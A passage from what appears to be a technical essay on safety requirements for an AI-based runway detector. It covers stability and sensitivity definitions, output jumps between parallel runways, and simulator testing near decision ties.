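Both authorities address stability. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, the domain is divided into boxes "to assess data density and model stability". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines sensitivity as "the change in the output with respect to an input perturbation". Checking either property would reveal a detector whose runway corners move when the image gets slightly brighter, but neither phrase distinguishes an unwanted jump in the output from one that the task requires.

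As the second section explained, no slope limit holds across a jump, such as a switch between two runways. The company could not meet any numerical limit at that point, however well the detector worked elsewhere.

The company could write two requirements instead. One would limit how far the calculated position may move for a given change in the image while the system follows the same runway. The other would list the places where the choice may switch and require every possible output there to be safe. Far from traffic, turning left and turning right may both be safe. With parallel runways, only one is correct, so when the choice is nearly tied, the system would have to withhold guidance until the pilot confirmed the runway.

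Withholding guidance introduces another threshold, as expected from Lamport's argument, but the company can make both sides of this one safe. If the pilot can see the runway and has enough height to go around, losing the guidance does no harm, and neither does keeping it while the choice is still clearly correct. Evidence for this requirement would come from simulator approaches that start close to the tie, with small changes in position, light and measured score. A random test set of ordinary approaches would contain very few of these.
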